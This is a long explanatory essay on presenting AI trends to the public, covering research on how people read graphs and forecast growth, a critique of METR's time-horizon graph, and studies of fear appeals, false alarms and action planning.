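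A short series may be easier to extrapolate correctly from numbers than from a graph. Banerjee and colleagues gave some participants a graph and others only the three numbers behind it, and those who saw the numbers underestimated the growth less.

### Turning a gradual change into yes or no

People may notice a gradual change more easily when a graph shows whether something happened each year than when it shows a yearly measurement. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

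People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though only the other group had seen any temperatures. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

Part of the reason seems to be that people saw a sudden change in the lake data. In a second experiment, 73% of the lake group and 56% of the temperature group said that their graph had a point of marked change. Neither graph had one, since the researchers had generated both with a constant trend. A statistical model for detecting sudden changes was also more likely to find them in the lake data. Yearly temperatures vary so much that a small shift is hard to see, whereas a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like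 a sudden change. People may also care more about losing ice-skating than about a degree of warming, but this seemed to matter mainly when the trend was unclear.

Liu and colleagues recommend yes-or-no displays, but their results don't show that the lake graph made people more accurate. The ratings of the town had no correct answer to compare against, and the people who reported a sudden change were wrong about the data. The researchers also didn't ask participants to predict future winters or measure whether they acted on climate change. A communicator who uses a yes-or-no display should probably show the underlying measurements next to it.

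For AI, a yes-or-no display might show whether any system could complete a particular task in each year. Someone could easily make the display alarming by including only tasks that AI had recently mastered. Choosing the tasks in advance, and continuing to show the ones AI still fails, would prevent this. The tasks should also bear on the danger, unlike chess.

A display that makes a change look larger helps only if the audience underestimates the change. *Know Your Stripes?* tested the climate graphics that show each year as a coloured stripe. Participants already thought the world had warmed much more than it has, and expected more warming than the UN climate panel's worst-case scenario. Those who saw the stripes for the first time gave even higher estimates. Designers should therefore find out what their audience believes before they design a graph.

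### Smoothed lines

Communicators often smooth a series by replacing each value with an average of recent ones. Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023), in *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, tested this with 999 people, who saw real COVID-19 case counts as daily bars, as a line showing the average of the previous seven days, or as both. The share of graphs in which people saw an upward or downward trend was 9 percentage points higher when the line was included, and people agreed slightly more about what would come next. They were more likely to report repeating patterns, such as the weekly dip when offices didn't report cases, if the graph included the bars.

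The average line sometimes led people to expect cases to fall. In one graph where cases rose throughout, the line had a sharp kink at its end. People who saw only the bars expected cases to keep rising, but many of those who saw the line took the kink for the top of a peak. Stein and colleagues didn't compare these predictions with what happened, so we can't tell from the study which display led to more accurate predictions.

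An average of past values also lags behind a growing quantity. If cases double every three days, the average of the last seven days is only about 56% of today's number. For an AI trend that doubles every six months, the average over the past year would be about 54% of the current value. Someone who extends the line from that average starts too low, even if they get the growth rate right.

### Totals and rates

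In the same epidemic, a graph of new cases per day can fall while a graph of total cases rises. The total is a stock, an amount that has built up, and new cases per day are a flow, the rate at which the stock changes. The usual illustration is a bathtub. Its water level keeps rising as long as more water enters through the tap than leaves through the drain, even if someone is slowly closing the tap.

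Many educated people misjudge how a quantity builds up over time. In 2007 John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney published experiments in which graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what emissions would have to do for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to stop rising. Emissions would have to fall until they equalled what oceans and plants removed, but most of the students thought the amount could stop rising while emissions were still higher than that. People who make this mistake will underestimate the danger of waiting, because they expect the problem to stop growing soon after emissions start to fall.

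The same confusion could arise with AI. Suppose companies have 100 units of computing power, add 50 in one year and 40 in the next, and none of it wears out. A newspaper could truthfully report that they added 20% less than the year before, even though their total rose from 150 to 190. If the danger depends on how much computing power exists, the total is the better measure. But a total can also exaggerate a problem. A running count of all AI accidents never falls, so each new accident sets a record, even in a year with very few.

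### When it is right to expect a trend to flatten

People who predict less growth than a formula gives may be drawing on real experience of trends that flatten. In 2013 Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers published experiments on trend damping, the tendency to forecast that a trend will weaken. People's forecasts were too low for steeply rising series, but too high for series that rose gently or were already levelling off. This pattern is hard to explain if people simply adjust too little from the last value they saw. Harvey and Reimers argued that people have adapted to an environment where steep trends usually flatten. If so, their forecasts are wrong in experiments partly because the trend in the experimenter's formula does not flatten.

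This is a fair objection to some of the COVID-19 studies. Banerjee and colleagues used data from Germany, the United States, France and Spain because the epidemic had hit those countries hard, so anyone who expected growth to slow was bound to look biased. A month later, the same person might have looked wise. Someone who had learned in March that numbers double every three days, and applied this to the total of 39,014 American deaths on 18 April, would have predicted almost 197,000 deaths a week later, when the actual total was 54,256.

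No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever. In a country with 8.6 million people, roughly the population of Switzerland, the epidemic that the Swiss students considered would have infected everyone within 40 days. What usually happens is closer to logistic growth, which starts out exponential and slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling. If r is the growth rate at the start and K is the ceiling, the growth rate at any moment is

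r(1 − N/K).

When the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, it still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% of the ceiling, it grows at 90%. With noisy data, both are hard to distinguish from pure exponential growth, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. A slight slowdown isn't very reassuring, because a quantity at 10% of its ceiling can still grow tenfold.

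Expecting an AI trend to flatten is reasonable if a person can say what will flatten it and roughly when. Shortages of electricity, money or chips might flatten it, but AI systems that speed up AI research could make it steeper for a while. The fact that no trend lasts forever isn't a reason to think this one will end before it becomes dangerous.

Uncertainty about the doubling time also has a larger effect the further ahead people look. If something doubles every six to nine months, it will be between 16 and 64 times as large in three years. The same uncertainty is easier to handle when expressed as time, as in "it will reach 16 times its present size in two to three years." But a date can sound like a promise, and if the trend levels off first, the quantity will never reach that size.

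### A procedure for presenting a trend

The experiments above tested individual techniques, mostly on students and paid online participants who were thinking about a pandemic or the weather. None tested a complete presentation of an AI trend, so the following order is only a reasonable proposal. Suppose the police recorded 50, 100, 200 and 400 cyberattacks by AI systems in four successive six-month periods.

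1. Say what the numbers count, and whether they are a stock or a flow. These are attacks per half-year, which is a flow. The total so far is 750. The flow matters more here, because it determines how many investigators the police need.

2. Print the raw numbers next to any graph. With only four of them, the graph may be unnecessary.

3. Give the doubling time, and say how long it has held. "The number has doubled every six months for a year and a half" is easier to extrapolate than "the number grows by 12% a month", and it lets readers see that the evidence consists of only three doublings.

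4. Use a linear axis to show what has happened and a logarithmic axis to show where a steady trend would lead. On the logarithmic axis, label some values between 100 and 1,000, and explain in a sentence that each equal distance is an equal multiple.

5. Take readers forward one doubling at a time. If the trend continued, there would be 800 attacks in the next half-year, then 1,600 and then 3,200.

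6. Turn the trend into a date for something readers care about. If the police can investigate at most 3,200 attacks per half-year, they will reach that limit in 18 months. Better security that lengthened the doubling time to nine months would move the date to 27 months from now, so it would gain nine months.

7. Give a range for the date, and separately the chance that it never comes. A doubling time of five to eight months would put the limit 15 to 24 months away. A forecaster might add that there is a 30% chance of the trend levelling off before then, and should say where that number comes from.

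8. Explain what could end the trend, and draw at least one line that flattens. Attackers might run out of easy targets, or companies might improve their defences. Part of the trend might also be an illusion, if the police have merely become better at recognising attacks by AI.

9. Write down in advance what would show that the trend has changed. For example, fewer than 600 attacks in the next half-year would mean that growth had slowed considerably. Publish the next figure on a fixed date, whether or not it is alarming.

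10. Test the presentation on people who haven't seen it. Ask them to read one value from the graph, predict another and name something that could prove the prediction wrong. If most of their predictions are too high, the presentation needs as much revision as it would if they were too low.

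## How well does the best-known graph of AI progress inform its readers?

The best-known graph of AI progress, which METR first published in March 2025, shows how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that each new AI model can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors now study it as closely as researchers do, and OpenAI and Anthropic try to outdo each other's scores. In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", a phrase that The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeats. Sydney Von Arx of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that "people are reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

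### How METR makes the graph

METR starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI model six times on every task.

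Models usually succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this pattern, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and s measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and s is 1, the model completes 50% of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 3 hours.

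Each point on the graph is a model, plotted by release date and time horizon. METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the slope gives the doubling time. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

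Readers can therefore get very different rates of progress depending on which article they read. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported a doubling every seven months, or a factor of about 3.3 a year. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the original graph had shown a doubling every four months, or a factor of eight a year.

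### What people get wrong about it

The hours on the graph are the time humans need to complete the tasks, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. One course page, *AI task horizons*, instead describes the graph as predicting how long AI agents can operate before they fail. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked on its own for more than 30 hours, while METR put that model's 50% time horizon at about two hours.

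The graph also doesn't cover all work. METR found similar growth in other areas, but very different time horizons (METR, 2026). Those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Even for software, METR compares AI with someone like a new hire, and a professional who already knows the code would often finish much sooner.

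A 50% success rate is also easy to mistake for reliability. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, correctly says that his chart uses a 50% success rate, but then describes the chart as showing the work AI can complete "reliably". The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard for this reason. A programmer who checks every result may find a system that succeeds half the time very useful, but a bank couldn't let it make payments unsupervised. METR's January post says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. In the example above, the model would reach 98% only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

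A 50% time horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks are in the first third can rely on the model for them much more than the average suggests.

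Coast FM reported that AI was getting "twice as good" with each doubling of its time horizon, but doubling the time horizon doesn't mean doubling ability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's own data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

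The easy stretch may explain some of the faster growth since 2024, but not all of it. Models crossed the stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1, released in December, had one of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about five hours in November 2025, so the time horizon doubled in a little under four months on average, even though models were already past the easy stretch.

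Finally, readers unused to logarithmic axes may mistake the straight line for slow, steady growth, although the same vertical distance can represent 9 extra minutes low on the graph and 90 extra hours higher up.

### One starting point and three forecasts

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The table projects all three figures one year ahead at three doubling times: the long-run one, the one since 2024, and four months, which lies between them.

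| Doubling time | February 2027, starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 66 hours | When 12 hours becomes a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 44 hours | 18 hours | 240 hours | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | 96 hours | 40 hours | 528 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 86 hours | 1,130 hours | January 2027 |

If the starting point is 12 hours, the forecasts for February 2027 range from about one working week to about five working weeks. If we include the uncertainty about the starting point, the highest forecast is more than sixty times the lowest, although both extremes are unlikely. The dates in the last column are only about a year apart, so here too a date is easier to use than a quantity.

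Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to a 50% success rate, it is near the slowest forecast for November, which is 32 hours with a 196-day doubling time, and well below the 57 and 100 hours that the faster rates imply. But Todd inferred the estimate from Anthropic's internal index of capability, not from tests on tasks of that length.

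### Too few long tasks

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the model completed some of METR's hardest tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, much as a teacher can't tell two excellent students apart with an easy exam. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the graph hid some of the uncertainty by cutting off the top of the interval.

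The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original data included only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. With 14 tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. The post adds that the tasks' topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar ones, even by accident.

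In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The page's data had not changed by 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

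Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In one new task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These are judgements by METR's own staff, but they cover the kind of work that the original graph left out.

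### Does the slope survive the criticism?

The harshest critics think the graph is close to worthless. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, many of them from its own circles. Unlike a programmer's work at a company, the tasks involve no colleagues, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. METR had listed these differences in its own paper. A reader who replied to Witkin on Transformer accepted that there were problems but thought people should still learn something from the graph, and asked critics to predict where its trend would fail.

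METR's main defence of the graph is that its slope matters more than any one model's time horizon. The January post says its author has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If METR overestimated every time horizon by the same factor, the line would be too high on the logarithmic axis but just as steep, so the doubling time would still be correct.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. That error equals 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months it would move a forecast date by about five months.

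The defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If METR got the short tasks right but overestimated how long people need for the long ones, recent models would look better than they are and the line would be too steep. This could easily happen, because METR has no measured human time for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. The slope also depends on which tasks are included. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

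Even if the graph's slope is correct for programming, it may be wrong for other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. If other abilities started from a lower level but improve at the same rate, they will reach the same point later. An ability 64 times behind would get there two years later, after six more doublings of four months each. If other abilities also improve more slowly, the gap will widen.

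Naam thinks this is happening with AI research itself. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's graph are 41 and 33 times as long, and he says the gap is growing.

OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's type of curve to these figures, the 50% time horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, but the 80% time horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

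This calculation is rough, especially for the 80% success rate, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in OpenAI's figures. It suggests that Naam can be right about slow progress on reliable work while METR's trend is roughly right at a 50% success rate. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Forecasters who expected too little or too much

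Both experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, have underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

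Using METR's trend doesn't prevent this error. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. A month later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She was careful not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. But in May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so her forecast of 24 hours by December looked too low.

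The opposite error can be far larger. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Suppose the largest run cost $1 million at the end of 2017 and the price of computing halved every two years. If the trend had continued, the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $2.4 trillion. No company spent close to that. The computing power behind the largest runs kept growing quickly, but slowly enough that companies could pay for it.

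Anyone could have done that sum in 2018 and seen that the trend had to slow within a few years. The limits on time horizons are harder to calculate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. Companies could increase this spending very fast while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part.

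There is also a reason to expect faster growth. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that figure from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Extending the trend at a constant rate assumes that these two influences will roughly cancel out, or that neither will matter much.

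### The same message for a general audience

A version for people who will never read METR's methods should avoid the term "time horizon", which sounds like a forecast or a working day. It should also say what the people and the machines were doing, and give the failure rate as well as the success rate. The mistaken descriptions above prove that people misread the graph but not how many do. An editor could find out by testing the original graph and a new version on separate groups of readers. The new version might read:

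METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on programming and similar computer tasks and compares them with skilled people. In early 2025, the best system could do tasks that take a person about an hour, but it failed half the time. A year later, the best system had the same failure rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, though the true figure could be as low as 5 or as high as 66. If progress continues at the pace of recent years, AI systems will probably be able to do month-long tasks of this kind half the time in 2027 or 2028, but progress could also slow down or speed up. AI does much worse at many other kinds of work, especially when success is hard to check. These tests don't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely it is to cause a disaster.

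## Does frightening people make them act?

People who warn about AI disagree about whether to frighten their audience. Fear might get people to act, or it might make them stop listening. Psychologists call messages that try to scare people into following advice "fear appeals", and have tested them since the 1950s, mostly on health topics such as smoking and tooth decay.

The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In it, a person first judges how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. Otherwise they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy).

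According to the summary in *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, people then try to control the danger if efficacy seems greater than the threat, and try to control their fear if the threat seems greater. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the risk as ways people control their fear. After seeing a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, a smoker who thinks nicotine patches work might buy some, while one who has already failed to quit five times might turn the packet over.

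Suppose an article tells a reader that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone but doesn't say how anyone could prevent it. Witte's model predicts that she will call it science fiction or stop reading, and that a more vivid article would make these reactions more likely. But threat and efficacy aren't measured in the same unit, so it is hard to say in advance when one will outweigh the other, and the model is better at explaining why a campaign failed than at predicting whether one will.

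### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. It compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder one or none. The frightening messages shifted a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means the average person who got one was closer to what the message recommended than about 61% of the comparison group.

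Messages that included an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.43, and those without one had an effect of 0.21. Efficacy statements seemed to help, but frightening messages generally didn't backfire without them, contrary to the strictest reading of Witte's model. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably made things worse. Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed this comparison. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-time acts, such as getting a vaccine, as for acts people had to repeat.

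Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a less favourable conclusion. They analysed the six experiments they found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). They advise using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. Kok, Ruiter and others argued against fear appeals again in 2018, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their paper.

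Six studies is a small number, but they measured what people did. In the larger meta-analysis, about four-fifths of the samples were measured on the day people saw the message, and many were measured only on attitudes or intentions. Newer research has the same problem. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

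Both sides agree that fear works better with efficacy, but they disagree about whether fear alone is slightly useful or useless. Even Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the larger meta-analysis, advised against using fear alone. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) quotes her as saying that teaching people the skills they need to change "will likely be more effective in most contexts".

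Telling people that an action works may matter more than telling them they can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with intentions or behaviour as the outcome. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action worked and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could do it made almost no difference (0.29 with such statements and 0.31 without). Only one study varied the two kinds of statement independently, so other differences between messages could explain these results. Telling people they can do something also may not convince them that they can. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found an effect of 0.98 for interventions that measurably raised both people's belief that the action worked and their belief that they could do it, though this came from only seven tests.

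Fear appeals about AI will probably do worse than these averages. A message about lung cancer can leave out the advice because people already know that quitting smoking helps, but few people know of anything that would reduce the risk from AI. The effect also varies by topic. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, where, as with AI, one person's actions barely change their own risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated 0.24 for environmental and social topics, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45.

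### Do reminders of death make people reject a message?

Trippenbach and colleagues give another reason to avoid frightening messages about AI. They argue that a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" reminds people of their own death, and that most people will protect themselves by dismissing the warning. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people defend their self-esteem and their culture's worldview.

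In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked some American participants to think about their own death and others to think about a neutral topic. All then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had thought about death favoured the pro-American writer more strongly.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that the organisers developed with advice from several of the original researchers, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The final estimate was g = 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17 (g is nearly the same measure as d).

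Defenders of the theory objected that the project hadn't followed its own plan. When they kept only laboratories with at least 40 people in each condition, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then tried 45 combinations of rules for excluding data, and most of the results favoured no effect. The timing may also have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, when Americans' feelings about their country may have been unusual.

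Bad timing can't explain every failure. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a set of failed replications, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* adds two more. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined the related claim that people who think about death stick more closely to whichever social norm is on their minds. The published effect was 0.34, but after corrections for selective reporting the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories confirmed that researchers can get people to think about death, but did not confirm that people then become defensive.

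Even the original experiment measured how people rated essays about America, not whether they rejected a warning. Studies of fear appeals provide more direct evidence. In 89 of the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the messages mentioned death, and none of the three predictions they drew from terror management theory held up. Warnings about extinction may still fail because people find them unbelievable or see nothing they can do about the risk, but researchers would have to test those warnings to find out.

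### People who expect a flood and don't prepare

Outside the laboratory, people who think they face a serious danger often do little about it. In 2013 Gisela Wachinger and colleagues reviewed European research on floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards, and called this the "risk perception paradox". They suggested three explanations. Some people know the risk and accept it, perhaps because they like living by the river. Others trust the authorities to protect them, or don't think preparing is their responsibility. Others, such as tenants who can't rebuild the ground floor, lack the means to prepare.

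The link between worry and preparation may be stronger than it looks in surveys. Someone who worries about floods and installs a barrier may then tell a researcher that her risk is low, because the barrier has made her safer. She would appear in the survey as a prepared person who isn't worried, even though worry made her prepare. Philip Bubeck and colleagues pointed out this problem in a 2012 review of research on floods. They also found that preparation was better predicted by people's beliefs about whether a precaution would work and whether they could manage it than by their perception of the risk.

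All three explanations could apply to AI. Some people think its benefits are worth the danger. Others, like many of the researchers Gates interviewed, leave the problem to governments or companies. And a worried voter can't inspect a laboratory. Frightening people more would do little to change any of this. Someone who trusts the authorities, for example, might learn more from a plain account of what the regulator has no power to check.

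### A message can spread without getting people to act

A large experiment on climate change shows that a message can succeed on one measure and fail on another. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also offered people a tedious task, searching pages of numbers, and had real trees planted in return.

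The most frightening intervention gave people alarming information about the effects of climate change. It increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but people who saw it did less of the tree-planting task. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Belief rose most, by 2.3%, when people considered how climate change affected where they lived. Support for policies rose most, by 2.6%, when they wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. The benefits were mostly limited to people who weren't already sceptical about climate change.

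The interventions may have reduced tree planting by tiring people, who had already spent several minutes reading or writing before the dull task began, in which case fear itself did no harm. But a campaign that judged messages by how often people shared them would still have chosen one that didn't increase effort on the task. The result for belief doesn't show that people ignore climate change because it is psychologically distant, since the intervention also told them about harm they might not have known about.

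### The cost of false alarms

A frightening warning that proves false may make people ignore the next one. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%.

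Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, so they couldn't see whether people had ignored the warnings. For a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues asked 4,162 people in the southeastern United States how they responded to warnings. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took protective action. Most thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, which may be why false alarms hadn't put them off. Death counts are more reliable than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter missed. False alarms probably do some harm, but nobody knows how much.

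Families know within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was a false alarm. It takes much longer to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe within twenty years, but a warning about a particular AI system can look like a false alarm within months. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still mention this when a company calls a new model dangerous, although the nine-month delay may have been a reasonable precaution.

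Giving a probability should help a little, because nobody can refute a 10% chance by pointing out that nothing happened. The size of the request matters too. People can put up with three out of four tornado warnings being false because taking shelter takes less than an hour. Someone who asks people to leave their careers needs much better evidence than someone who asks them to make a phone call.

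### From intention to action

In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones published an experiment that separated the effects of fear from those of a plan. They gave Yale students either a mild or a frightening booklet about tetanus. The frightening one made students more likely to say they wanted a vaccine, but not more likely to get one. Some students were also given a campus map with the health centre marked and were asked to look through their week for a convenient time to go. About 28% of these students got the vaccine, compared with about 3% of those who had only read a booklet.

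Each of these two groups had only about 30 students, so the difference was roughly eight students against one. Another group received the plan without either booklet, and none of them got the vaccine. The students apparently needed both a reason to go and a plan for going. This fits the radon experiment, in which the how-to video helped most among people who had already decided to test.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer later developed a more precise kind of plan, which he called an implementation intention. It has the form "If situation X arises, then I will do Y", for example "If I have finished lunch on Tuesday, then I will order the radon kit." Choosing the situation in advance makes it easier to notice, so people are less likely to forget or miss the opportunity, and they don't have to decide again when it comes.

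Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found that making plans had an effect of d = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. A more recent meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when people were strongly motivated and rehearsed them.

Outside the laboratory, the gains are often small:

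- Katherine Milkman and colleagues asked employees to write down the date and time at which they would get a flu vaccine. About 37% got one, compared with 33% of employees who received only a reminder of when the clinics were open.
- David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested phone calls before a 2008 primary election. Asking people when they would vote and how they would get there raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among those reached. Simply encouraging them to vote had no clear effect.
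- Mariana Carrera and colleagues had gym members plan their visits, and found no increase in how often they went.

Deadlines can also help. Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people a voucher for a pastry shop that was valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer deadline were more confident that they would use it, but only 6% did, compared with 31% of those with the shorter one. A distant deadline may even be worse than none. When Stephen Knowles and colleagues invited people to complete a survey that would earn money for charity, they got fewer replies with a one-month deadline than with a one-week deadline or no deadline at all. The one-month deadline may have made the survey seem less urgent.

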